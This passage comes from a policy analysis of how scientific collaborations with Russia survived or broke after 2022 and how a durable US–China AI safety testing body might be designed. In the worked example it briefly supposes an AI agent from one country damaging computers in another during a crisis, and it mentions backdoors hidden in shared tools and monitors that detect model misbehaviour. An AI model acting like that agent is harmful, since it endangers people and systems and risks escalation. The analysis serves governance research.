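Russia decided some outcomes itself. It recalled its staff from the launch site in French Guiana and left both the Barents council and ICES, but it stayed in ITER and on the space station. Every surviving collaboration needed Russia's cooperation as well as its partners'. Russia lost its Mars mission, its contracts with FAIR and its agreement with CERN because its partners stopped the work. Its choices help to explain the withdrawals, but not these losses.

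The timing of each decision may also have mattered. Diplomats told The Geneva Observer that international organisations in Geneva adopted their first measures against Russia when most people expected a short war, and that many of those measures would have been easy to reverse. One diplomat recalled that at CERN "it was sanction first and ask questions second".

MIT and the German institutes likewise acted within days, before anyone knew how long the war would last. CERN's council voted on its agreement with JINR more than two years later, when it knew much more about the consequences. A fixed renewal date can therefore help an agreement survive by delaying the decision until after the initial shock. Russia's own agreement with CERN also had a fixed renewal date, but the council voted to end it almost two years into the war.

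### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of seven features, especially when several of the features tend to occur together. The cases also influenced one another. ESA took part in two of them, Norway in two others, and CERN's council decided another two. Large, famous projects are better documented than small ones, so the comparison largely misses ties that lapsed or continued without publicity, which could distort the results in either direction.

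Some entries in the first table depend on judgement, which hindsight can bias. Russia may look replaceable at FAIR because FAIR has started replacing it, and irreplaceable on the space station because the partnership has lasted. A fairer test would rate each partner's replaceability before a rupture, using its contracts and lists of qualified suppliers, and then compare the ratings with what happened.

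Most of Russia's partners in these projects condemned the invasion, and many coordinated their sanctions. The outcomes could be different in a dispute that divided the partners. Of the eight cases, only ITER comes close to that situation, because its members include China and India.

Several outcomes could still change. CERN, for example, can still stop JINR's agreement from renewing again.

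## What the breaks cost and whether cooperation should be hard to end

Rules that keep a country in a project are worth copying only if the cooperation they protect does more good than harm. Researchers have measured part of the harm done by the breaks with Russia, mainly by counting joint papers and testing how well Arctic field stations represent the region without the Russian ones. It is much harder to measure whether the breaks did any political good.

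### Joint papers since 2022

Russian scientists publish much less than before the invasion, but it is unclear how much of the decline is due to the loss of foreign partners. *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, an analysis published in Times Higher Education, reports that Russian output in Web of Science, a large index of journals, fell from 6,265 papers in January 2022 to 3,282 two years later. The share with a foreign co-author varied between 37 and 47 per cent during 2022 and then stayed around 40 per cent. The analysis therefore attributes the decline mainly to departmental cuts, the repression of academic freedom and the emigration of leading researchers.

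Joint papers kept a steady share of Russian output, so if that output halved, the number of joint papers roughly halved too. The monthly figures probably exaggerate the drop, because indexes take time to add new papers. In Scopus, another index, Russian output fell by 24 per cent between 2021 and 2024, to 100,900 papers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's science funding drops below 1% of GDP, falling behind globally*.

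China overtook Germany and the United States as Russia's main research partner in 2023, mostly because Russia's ties with those two countries had shrunk. Science|Business reported in *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* that Russia and China published 3,280 joint papers that year, down from 3,538 in 2022, though it expected late additions to raise the 2023 figure by a few hundred. China's share of Russian collaboration rose only slightly, from 7.1 per cent in 2021 to 7.4 per cent in 2023, according to Times Higher Education.

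More recent figures suggest some growth. In 2024 Russians published 19,299 international papers in Scopus, and 4,160 of them, almost 22 per cent, had Chinese co-authors. The Russian broadcaster Пятый канал reported these figures, citing data from Moscow's Higher School of Economics. International papers made up about a fifth of Russia's Scopus output that year, half the share that the Web of Science researchers found. The two indexes cover different journals, so trends within one index are more reliable than comparisons between them.

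A shift towards India is harder to see. India stayed broadly neutral on the war, but Science|Business found that its joint work with Russia, which had grown since about 2000, seems to have stalled in 2023. Those who compiled the 2024 figures nevertheless list India, Egypt, Iran and Turkey among the countries with which Russian scientists are strengthening ties.

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) used a third index, OpenAlex, to follow researchers who published from Russia before 2014 and gave only Russian affiliations from then until 2023. The table shows how their foreign collaboration shifted between regions.

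| Partner region | Share in 2013 (%) | Share in 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Western and northern Europe | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| East and South-East Asia, mainly China | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| West and Central Asia | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Rest of the world | 4.2 | 11.7 |

Europe's share fell by almost six percentage points in the eight years to 2021, before the full-scale war, and by another five in the next two years. The later drop may understate the break, since many papers published in 2023 came from research that began before the invasion.

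Ding left out papers with more than 100 authors, which excludes most work from the large CERN experiments. That matters because half of Russia's international collaboration was in astronomy and in nuclear and particle physics, according to King's College London's *Stumbling bear, soaring dragon* (2022). The institutional breaks therefore hit the fields where Russian scientists had worked most with foreigners.

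Two other studies support this. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024* (Hladchenko, 2026) found that in nine EU countries, papers with authors from Russia and at least two other countries became rarer in physics and astronomy after the EU cut off Russian public bodies in 2022, but more common in medicine. *The relative intensity of bilateral and multilateral co-authorship with Russia since 1995* (Engels and Rousseau, 2025) found that Russia's two-country papers with Germany, Bulgaria and Ukraine fell rapidly, while its papers involving more countries declined more gradually. Staying in a large international team is easier than starting a new project with one Russian partner.

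Russia also lost researchers. Ding counted more than 5,500 who left the country and published abroad in 2023, and found that the number still active in Russia had fallen by over 60,000 since 2021. Ding counted researchers as active only in years when they published, so the fall may include some who were still working but published nothing in 2023. Departures had already begun to rise around 2020. With only two years of data after the invasion, Ding could not firmly separate the war's effect from that earlier trend, and warned against reading the results as definitive causal effects.

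### Blind spots in the Arctic

Russia has about half of the Arctic's land, and most Western researchers can no longer use Russian field stations. In *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2024), López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues estimated how this affects INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north.

They used eight climate models to compare conditions at 60 station locations, 17 of them in Russia, with conditions across the whole region. For each of eight variables, including temperature, precipitation, vegetation and soil carbon, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution for the stations and the one for the region. A gap of zero would mean that the stations covered the region's range of conditions in the right proportions. For scale, they calculated the same gap between the Arctic of 2016–2020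 and the Arctic that the models project for 2096–2100 under high emissions.

The network was biased even with Russia in it. Its stations tend to be in slightly warmer and wetter places than the Arctic as a whole, with deeper snow, less vegetation and less soil carbon. Without Russia, the network loses about half of its stations in the northern forest zone, and none of those left represents Siberia's taiga. For precipitation and vegetation, excluding Russia added a bias about as large as the change projected over almost 80 years of climate change.

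López-Blanco and colleagues compared how well two sets of places represent a region. They did not test any forecast, so their result does not mean that climate forecasts are now off by 80 years. *The war in Ukraine hits climate science* (2026), a news item from López-Blanco's own university, Aarhus, makes this less clear by suggesting that the Arctic may already have changed as much as scientists had expected it to by 2100.

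A second study concerns permafrost, the frozen ground that releases carbon dioxide and methane as it thaws. Russia has two-thirds of the northern permafrost area. In *Russian collaboration loss risks permafrost carbon emissions network*, Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede (2024) calculated how much of the variety of Arctic ecosystems the existing measuring sites capture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full network scored 0.55, which fell to 0.36 without its 27 Russian sites.

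They then asked whether new sites elsewhere could make up for the loss. Building 27 in North America, chosen to resemble the Russian ones, would raise the score only to 0.43. More sites would not close the gap, because some Russian permafrost landscapes have no North American equivalent. The Arctic data are therefore harder to replace than ESA's Mars lander.

Both studies remove every Russian site, so they describe the worst case. Schuur and colleagues thought some countries might keep working with Russian scientists, but expected the network to shrink over time. One project was about to ship at least three new measuring towers to Russia when the war began in 2022, and sent them to Alaska and Canada instead. Sue Natali, who leads the project, told Mongabay she would still like to send a tower to Russia, even if scientists there could only store the readings for later (*Freeze on Russian collaboration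 disrupts urgently needed permafrost data flow*, 2024).

Nobody had solved the problem by 2026. López-Blanco and his colleagues were combining satellite data, models and measurements from similar landscapes outside Russia, an approach he called "far better than nothing". Only two Russians had registered for that year's Arctic Science Summit Week in Aarhus, and it was unclear whether Denmark would let them in.

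### The case for keeping contact

In spring 2022 the particle physicist Hannes Jung and others founded the Science4Peace Forum to promote peace through science. Physics Today reported that Jung and other critics of the boycott think CERN's break with Russia contradicts the laboratory's history of bringing scientists together across borders.

The case for making cooperation hard to end depends on three claims: that contact between scientists keeps a channel open between enemies, that the two sides use that channel when they need it, and that the channel is worth more than what the aggressor gains from the cooperation.

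Contact can continue during a war. Flight controllers in Houston and Moscow never stopped coordinating, and Norwegian and Russian officials agreed on a cod quota every year. Terry Callaghan, a British Arctic researcher, points out that Western scientists could still meet Soviet ones during the Cuban missile crisis, and urges colleagues to "defy the authorities" and share data indirectly. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, rejects the comparison. Sher told Physics Today that the war in Ukraine is "a hot war" and that scientific relations will resume when it ends.

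There is much less evidence that anyone has used these channels for politics. The partners used them to fix problems in their shared work, such as the air leak on the space station and the 2025 fishing dispute. The July 2026 meeting between the heads of NASA and Roscosmos went slightly further, because better coordination to avoid collisions would also protect satellites unrelated to the station.

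These benefits were real, but they fall short of what people usually mean by science diplomacy. NASA's accounts of the station, Jørgensen's study of the fisheries commission and The Geneva Observer's reporting on CERN do not describe a scientist or agency passing on a political message about Ukraine or calming a military confrontation. Such contacts could have happened in secret, but until an example comes to light, their possible value is a weak reason to keep a project going.

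Governments also have other ways to talk. Balton and Haig noted that in the Arctic, states that avoid Russia in one forum meet it in another. A scientific link would be most useful if embassies and military hotlines failed, but that is also when a government would be most tempted to cut it.

Whether the benefits of cooperation outweigh what Russia gains from it depends on the project. Fishing brings Russia tax revenue, but without joint quotas both Norway and Russia could lose the stock. ITER gives Russia engineering knowledge that is hard to value, and gives the other members parts they cannot quickly replace. Cooperation on measuring Siberian permafrost gives Russia little data it could not collect alone, and without those measurements everyone else knows less about the climate. This makes Arctic monitoring one of the best candidates for an exception, even if scientific cooperation does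 nothing for peace.

### The case for ending it

Supporters of a boycott argue that cooperation makes an aggressor look respectable, gives it useful technology and weakens the penalty for its aggression.

Olga Polotska, who heads Ukraine's national research foundation, told Science|Business that even private collaboration is unacceptable, because Russian researchers belong to Russian institutions and are therefore "part of the system". Ukrainian scientists had been moving away from Russian partners since 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea, and Poland is now their strongest foreign partner.

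Russia has used shared projects for publicity, as with the separatist flags on the space station and its science minister's visit to ITER. It is unclear whether this persuaded anyone that Russia's conduct was acceptable. NASA publicly rebuked Russia over the flags, which shows that a partner can keep working with Russia while refusing to endorse its conduct.

The risk of transferring technology varies more between fields than between types of agreement. Critics have found plausible routes from ITER and JINR to Russia's arms industry, but have not traced any particular technology into a weapon. The concern is more direct at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which has worked on military projects since it was founded. The United States has sanctioned the institute, and Alexander Nozik, a physicist there, told Science|Business that the sanctions block all research collaboration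 with it and stop it from buying American hardware or software. Freezing cod research would do much less than these sanctions to keep useful technology from Russia's armed forces.

The risk of exclusion from science did not deter Russia, which invaded even though CERN, ESA and the German funders could all stop working with it. A supporter of the boycott could reply that Moscow had learned from the response to its annexation of Crimea to expect little punishment. After the annexation, CERN made JINR an observer and signed a new agreement with Russia. On this view, the breaks of 2022 matter mostly as a warning to the next government that considers a war. It is reasonable to hope that the warning will work, but the Russian cases cannot show whether it will.

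### Russian policy and Russian scientists

The breaks have not visibly changed Russian policy. On 28 September 2026, more than four years after the breaks began, Russia attacked the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine in Kyiv. A week later, six of Europe's largest research organisations condemned the attack in a joint statement (CNRS, *The G6 Condemns the Attacks on the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). The six, which together employ 135,000 people, are France's CNRS, Italy's CNR, Spain's CSIC, and Germany's Max Planck Society, Helmholtz Association and Leibniz Association.

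After the freeze of 2022, the German organisations had little left to threaten Russia with. A boycott that starts at full strength sends a clear message, but its supporters can't escalate it later and can bargain only by offering to resume cooperation.

A boycott can aim to weaken a country's capacity as well as change its policy. *International Isolation Deprives russian Scientists of Prospects* (2025), published by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, claims that isolation has set Russian science back by years. The agency serves one side in the war, but part of its claim fits the publication data. UNITED24 Media reported that Russia's share of the world's papers in electronics and information technology fell from 3.42 to 1.49 per cent over four years. Ding also found declines in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science among researchers who stayed, and attributed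 them to sanctions that restrict equipment, software and foreign contacts.

However, most weapons research is secret, so published papers reveal little about it. Isolation may even push some institutes closer to the military. For decades the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology trained students for jobs at the world's leading technology companies. It is now losing researchers and foreign ties, but its military work has made it indispensable at home, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia’s leading technical universities internationally* (2026). Its rector still plans to expand it and build a technology park. The institute had close ties to the defence industry long before 2022, but the boycott weakened its alternatives to military work.

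Some Russian officials also welcomed the separation. Mikhail Kovalchuk of the Kurchatov Institute called the break with CERN a "gift". Nozik said the government had warned scientists against working with "unfriendly countries". Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born researcher in France who helps run T-invariant, added that Russia was prosecuting more scientists for allegedly giving secrets to foreigners. Cutting off foreign contacts is a poor way to pressure a government that already wants its scientists to have fewer of them.

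Officials have a reason to present a loss as a victory, so Kovalchuk's remark may not reflect what Moscow wants. Russia has kept its seats in ITER and the Arctic Council, which suggests that it values formal standing. Exclusion from such bodies might therefore hurt the government more than a doctoral student's loss of access to CERN, but the other members could not expel Russia from either one.

Much of the harm fell on individual scientists instead. Doctoral students lost their places at CERN, and Nozik lost access to his private account on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Scientists who emigrated often lost seniority. Ding found that in most of the main host countries, Russian emigrants became less likely to be first or last author, the positions that usually mark the leaders of a project. T-invariant's *The Perils of the Pivot East* (2025) warns that, as researchers have turned to new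 partners in Asia, serious scientists are now working with fraudulent ones.

None of this compares with the harm the war did to Ukrainian scientists. Ding found that the number active in Ukraine fell by 13,000 between 2021 and 2023, in a much smaller research system than Russia's. Keeping Russian institutes in joint projects would not have prevented that loss.

Most Western institutions took a position between Jung's and Polotska's, stopping official cooperation but not forbidding their researchers to write papers with individual Russians. Times Higher Education noted that scientific journals largely refused Ukrainian calls to reject Russian manuscripts. Academies were divided. Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, belongs to the alliance that recommended the German freeze, while the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of academies, appealed in 2022 for science to exclude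 nobody.

This compromise spares some individuals but works far better for theorists than for experimenters. Two mathematicians can write a paper by email, but a physicist who needs a particle collider, or a climate scientist who needs a tower in Siberia, depends on institutions that no longer deal with each other.

### When members cannot remove one of their number

If members cannot expel a partner, they lose the clearest way to show together that its conduct is unacceptable. They also have to keep making decisions with it, such as whether to extend the ITER treaty. Their last resort is to leave and rebuild the project elsewhere, which harms them as well.

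Partners can halt joint work with a member without expelling it, as FAIR and the seven Arctic states did with Russia. The protection a permanent seat gives an aggressor therefore depends on what comes with the seat. At FAIR, Russia kept little more than its shares, while at ITER it also kept its right to technical information.

Guaranteeing members their seats also has advantages. Governments are more willing to pay for a machine that will take decades to build if a later majority cannot expel them. The guarantee also protects a project from hasty decisions early in a crisis. Without it, a majority could use the power to expel an aggressor against a member for a much weaker reason, such as a trade dispute.

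Members could keep most of these advantages by making expulsion very hard while allowing a large majority to suspend particular rights, such as voting, access to sensitive technology or hosting meetings. They could agree in advance that suspensions would not cover safety information or basic environmental measurements, so that a political dispute would not create another gap like the one in Siberia.

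Such a suspension would need a rule for ending it. CERN's restrictions on JINR, which have no end date, have stayed almost unchanged since March 2022. A suspension that lapsed unless members voted to renew it would make them reconsider regularly, but it would also give the suspended government a date to wait for.

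## Designs for AI technical cooperation that could withstand a rupture

The United States and China lead the world in AI, but their governments do almost no technical work on it together, so a rupture would interrupt little. Both countries took part in an international report on AI safety in 2024, and in September 2026 their presidents agreed to hold talks on AI. Neither the report nor the agreement commits them to joint technical work, so the rules for such work have not been set.

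### International AI bodies in late 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, allows at most two members of the same nationality and excludes military AI from the panel's work. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report. It relies on the UN's existing resources and on voluntary contributions.

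The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Newsday reported that the United States lost by 117 votes to two, and that only Paraguay voted with it. The panel went on to release a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

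A single government would find it hard to stop this panel. No state holds a seat, so none can halt the work by withdrawing, and the resolution gives governments no right to recall a member. But the members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution lets the Assembly decide on the panel's future at a review in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, but does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. Someone would still have to appoint new members, so in practice the panel needs renewed support every three years.

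The International AI Safety Report does a similar job without a UN mandate. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), Britain's science ministry led the work, and 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part in the interim report of May 2024. The United States and China were among the 30. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the writers. They decide what the report contains, so no government can veto a finding. But no treaty commits any government to support another edition.

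National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Each institute pays for its own work. In a pilot exercise described by Bucknall and colleagues, the network tested models with software from two of its members, Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*. This is joint technical work, but the countries involved are mostly allies.

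China's own project has a firmer legal basis. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in President Putin's office, among the signatories. By August WAICO had 37 members, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European standards project in China. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country.

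WAICO deals only with civilian AI. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its Council seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so with 37 members, 25 could hold a meeting, and 17 votes would carry a decision if all 25 voted. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and members can leave on a year's notice. Members pay annual contributions, and the Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other donors.

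Because WAICO does not include the United States, it has no American–Chinese cooperation to protect. Other governments may also doubt its neutrality, since, according to Magliveras, China devised the project and has so far carried it out alone. Ukrainian critics raise a similar objection to JINR.

The two governments also talk directly. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up both a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

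The two governments described this agreement differently. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. The White House used the term, but the Chinese State Council's statement still called the technology AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese version put it in November.

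As of 17 November, the US-China AI talks had not yet taken place. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

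| Body | Legal basis | Members | Funding | Decision rule | End date or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN resolution | 40 experts | UN resources and voluntary contributions | None in the resolution | Members' terms end in February 2029 |
| International AI Safety Report | Request from governments after a summit | 30 countries, the EU and the UN in 2024 | British government | Writers decide the text | Each edition needs new support |
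| Network of safety institutes | Joint statement | Ten founders, without China | Each institute pays its own costs | Voluntary agreement | No fixed end |
| WAICO | Treaty | 37 countries, without the United States | Members and approved donors | Consensus, then two-thirds | Exit on a year's notice |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement between presidents | Two governments | Each government's own budget | Both must agree | None published |

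### Proposals modelled on CERN, ITER and the IAEA

Some researchers and company leaders want a more ambitious project, a "CERN for AI", which usually means a publicly funded laboratory with a large shared computer. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a version for safety research, in which several states would build a computing cluster and share the cost, as states do at CERN and on the space station. The cluster could also be a place to test methods of checking how a computer is being used.

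A shared computing cluster would give members something to lose by leaving. But researchers would mostly use it remotely, so the host could cut off a country's access within minutes. The cluster would also depend much less on its users' skills than CERN's experiments depended on those of Russian scientists.

Under an ITER model, each member would supply part of the machine. But unlike ITER, an AI cluster consists mostly of equipment its owners can buy, and they would replace the chips every few years anyway. The most advanced chips are hard to replace, but the United States already restricts their export to China, so it is unlikely to promise China a lasting supply.

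The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Bucknall and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent for a narrower task: outsiders would check, without seeing a company's model weights, that the company protects them. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

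An inspection agency would give each rival access to the other's sites, which only the other can grant. But it would first need agreed limits to check, and the United States and China have none on training or using AI beyond their statement on nuclear weapons.

### Topics that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work would be least risky for rivals to do together. They consider whether joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a flaw or misuse shared resources. The table summarises how they apply these four concerns to four areas of research.

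| Area | Main concern | Less risky work |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner could hide a backdoor | Open development of tools that check only agreed facts |
| Shared protocols and standards | Governments or companies could bend the rules in their own favour | Writing down practices that all sides already know |
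| Shared infrastructure | A partner could misuse computing power or tamper with software | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations of models | Tests could reveal secrets or show how to bring out dangerous abilities | Tests for false or biased content, and research on whether tests are reliable |

The paper rates verification and protocols as easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, and infrastructure and evaluations as harder ones. This assessment is based on reasoning, without any trials with Chinese partners. All 22 authors worked at North American or European institutions, and Chinese officials might rank the dangers differently. The paper also does not assess how much each kind of cooperation would help, which matters because some of the riskiest tests cover the most serious threats.

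One of its suggestions fits the new incident channel well. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and what information to pass on. The presidents' agreement did not publicly settle these details, and neither side would have to show the other a model to work them out.

Rivals can also share technical knowledge once instead of building a lasting institution. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The Soviet Union would have kept that knowledge through any later crisis, so this kind of help does not need an agreement that survives a rupture.

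### How AI differs from the Russian cases

Companies own the leading AI systems. A government can promise foreign scientists time on a public machine, but it can promise access to a company's model only if the company agrees or a law requires it. Companies may also leave a collaboration before the law requires them to. An AI company's lawyers could be as cautious about a joint test as European banks were about Russia's payment to the European XFEL.

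AI knowledge is also easier to copy than most of what ITER or CERN shared. A partner who learned how to make a fusion magnet would still need a specialised factory, but someone who obtained a model's weights would need only computers to run it. The same model might write ordinary software and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so export officers can't reliably separate its civilian part from its military part.

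American and Chinese AI safety researchers don't share anything like the International Space Station, which needs both the United States and Russia to keep it running. If they stopped talking, each country could keep building and testing its own models. Leaving would therefore often seem to do little harm in the first weeks of a crisis, even if it made accidents more likely later.

Export controls already divide the two countries and can also tighten at short notice, which makes cooperation harder. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of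 the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Two institutes could plan a transfer for months and then find that it needs official approval.

The same draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. An AI agreement limited to published work would therefore be much less exposed to such controls.

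### Which features carry over

A rule against expelling members would be easy to write, but it would protect them less than it does at ITER, because the other members of an AI body could copy its documents and software and start a new body within days. The rule would still prevent a majority from removing a rival in the first week of a crisis. Appointing individual experts, as on the UN panel, offers similar protection without giving any country a permanent seat.

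Renewing an agreement automatically unless a large majority votes to end it works only if there are enough members. If the United States and China are the only two, either can make the agreement useless by refusing to take part, whatever the voting rule. In a larger body, countries that want to keep a channel open can form a blocking minority, as they did when CERN voted on its agreement with JINR.

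Automatic renewal carries a particular risk in AI because it could preserve safety tests that no longer measure anything. A test can become useless within months if models learn to pass it or its questions leak into their training data. The agreement could renew automatically while each test in it came up for regular review.

A separate technical level is the easiest feature to carry over, because much of it already exists. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than those from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. But the experts who know the most advanced models often work for companies that restrict what they can discuss. Governments can also order their experts to stop,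 as seven governments did in the Arctic Council.

A sanctions exemption would have to be in place before the rupture. As with ITER and the space station, a promise in the agreement would not override national export controls, so each government would need to write the exemption into its own rules. A later government could still repeal it. An exemption for published tests and discussions of them would be easier to defend than one for advanced models or chips.

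Mutual dependence transfers least well to AI cooperation. The partners could try to create it, for example by encrypting a set of secret test questions so that neither could read them without the other. But either partner could write new questions far more easily than it could build a new space station.

A future agreement to limit dangerous AI development might create a stronger form of dependence, because neither country could check the other's compliance without its cooperation. As with the cod fishery, a break could lead both countries to abandon restraint and leave both worse off. Unlike overfishing, though, a secret training run could be hard to detect, so one side might think it could gain by cheating.

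### A worked example: the Joint Test Library

The Joint Test Library is a hypothetical body that shows how these features might work together. It has 12 member countries, including the United States and China, each represented by a public institute. Its 15 staff in Singapore maintain tests of whether models give false information and whether monitoring software detects when a model misbehaves. They also maintain an agreed definition of an AI incident.

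Under the agreement, members run the tests at home, on models from their own companies, and decide which results to share. Nobody has to send a model or its weights abroad.

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Scope | The Library accepts only tests that it can publish. It excludes tests of cyberattack or weapons skills, and techniques for bringing out a model's hidden abilities. |
| Membership | Members cannot expel each other. Eight of the 12 can suspend a member's vote for six months at a time. |
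| Renewal | The agreement lasts five years and renews for another five unless eight members vote to end it at least six months before expiry. |
| Withdrawal | A member can leave on a year's notice and keep a copy of everything. |
| New tests | Scientists review each proposal in writing. It passes after 30 days unless scientists from five countries object. |
| Old tests | Staff mark a test as outdated after a year unless scientists from eight countries confirm it. |
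| Export rules | The agreement takes effect only after every member has exempted published tests, and discussions of them, from its export controls and sanctions. |
| Money | Members pay two years in advance, in cash or by lending staff. |
| Security | Institutes in two countries check every change for hidden flaws. Three countries keep full copies of the Library. |
| Incidents | Each member names an official whom the others can contact at any time. No vote can suspend this contact. |

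Suppose two years after the Library opens, a clash at sea leads the United States and China to impose sweeping sanctions on each other. Six other members support the United States and four stay neutral.

On day one, the American government tells its institute to stop working with Chinese scientists, which the agreement cannot prevent. The Library's next meeting is cancelled, but its tests stay online, and institutes around the world can still run them. The exemption makes it legal to report an error to a Chinese colleague, although many scientists will wait for a lawyer to confirm that. The staff in Singapore have money in the bank, so neither rival needs to send the other a payment that week.

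The incident contacts matter most at this point. If an AI agent from one country damaged computers in the other during a military crisis, the victim might take the damage for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could help if the official who received it believed it. The clause keeps the contact legal and gives each side a named person to call, but a government can still order its official not to answer.

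By month three, the United States and its six supporters have tried to suspend China's vote, but they have only seven of the eight votes they need. They stay away from meetings instead, as the seven Arctic states did in 2022, but some of their scientists resume work in writing. The staff keep correcting errors.

New tests are harder to add because five objections are enough to block one. The seven countries can block any Chinese proposal, and China and the four neutral countries can together block any American one, so only tests acceptable to both groups can be approved. An American AI company also stops using the Library, because its lawyers do not want its name to appear in reports beside that of a sanctioned Chinese institute. The company never signed the agreement, so it has no obligations to the Library.

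The agreement comes up for renewal in year three of the rupture. Seven members vote to end it, again one short of the threshold, so it renews for five more years. One neutral country could have ended it by switching its vote, so the choice of members matters as much as the threshold. The founders would need to include enough countries that neither rival could easily win over.

By then, the working library's advance payments have run out, and the neutral members can afford only a few staff. Neither group can gather the eight countries needed to confirm old tests, so most of those tests carry a warning that they are outdated. The United States and its allies keep newer tests in their own network, while China has begun a separate collection with other partners.

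Some useful things survive, including the shared definitions, the list of contacts and a common format that would make the two collections easier to combine later. These have some value for a body with a small budget, but far less survives than on the space station, where daily work continued. The Library survives formally and, to a small extent, in practice, much like the European XFEL's tie with Russia.

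Different clauses would replace this problem with others, because no voting rule can make rivals want the same tests. If five countries could confirm old tests, either group could keep the Library looking current, but the other group might stop trusting it. If the staff could add tests without the members' consent, the collection would stay up to date, but governments would be less willing to join.

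### Could durable ties leak capabilities?

Critics could object that a lasting agreement gives a rival more time to learn, in addition to the general case against ties that are hard to end. Bucknall and colleagues describe how this could happen through evaluations. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives developers a target to work towards. Methods for bringing out a model's best performance can also improve how it performs in ordinary use. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers see what it can do, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems.

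A durable agreement could make such leaks harder to stop. Members might discover that a partner was using joint tests to improve a cyber weapon, but lack the votes to suspend that partner. Regular meetings would also give intelligence services a chance to recruit foreign experts, whatever the official agenda.

The Joint Test Library reduces this risk by publishing everything it accepts and leaving out the most sensitive subjects. China would learn nothing from its tests that any other reader could not. But the library excludes the tests governments most need, those of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Critics could also ask why countries need a treaty to share material they are willing to publish. The treaty would offer a modest gain by adding maintenance, independent checks and a list of emergency contacts.

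Rivals that wanted to collaborate on more dangerous tests would need a separate agreement, which should be easy to end. Each side could share one test at a time, check how the other used it, and stop the exchange at once if something went wrong. Tying that work to a body designed to outlast a rupture would put both at risk, because a leak from the secret tests could give governments a reason to abandon the public ones too.
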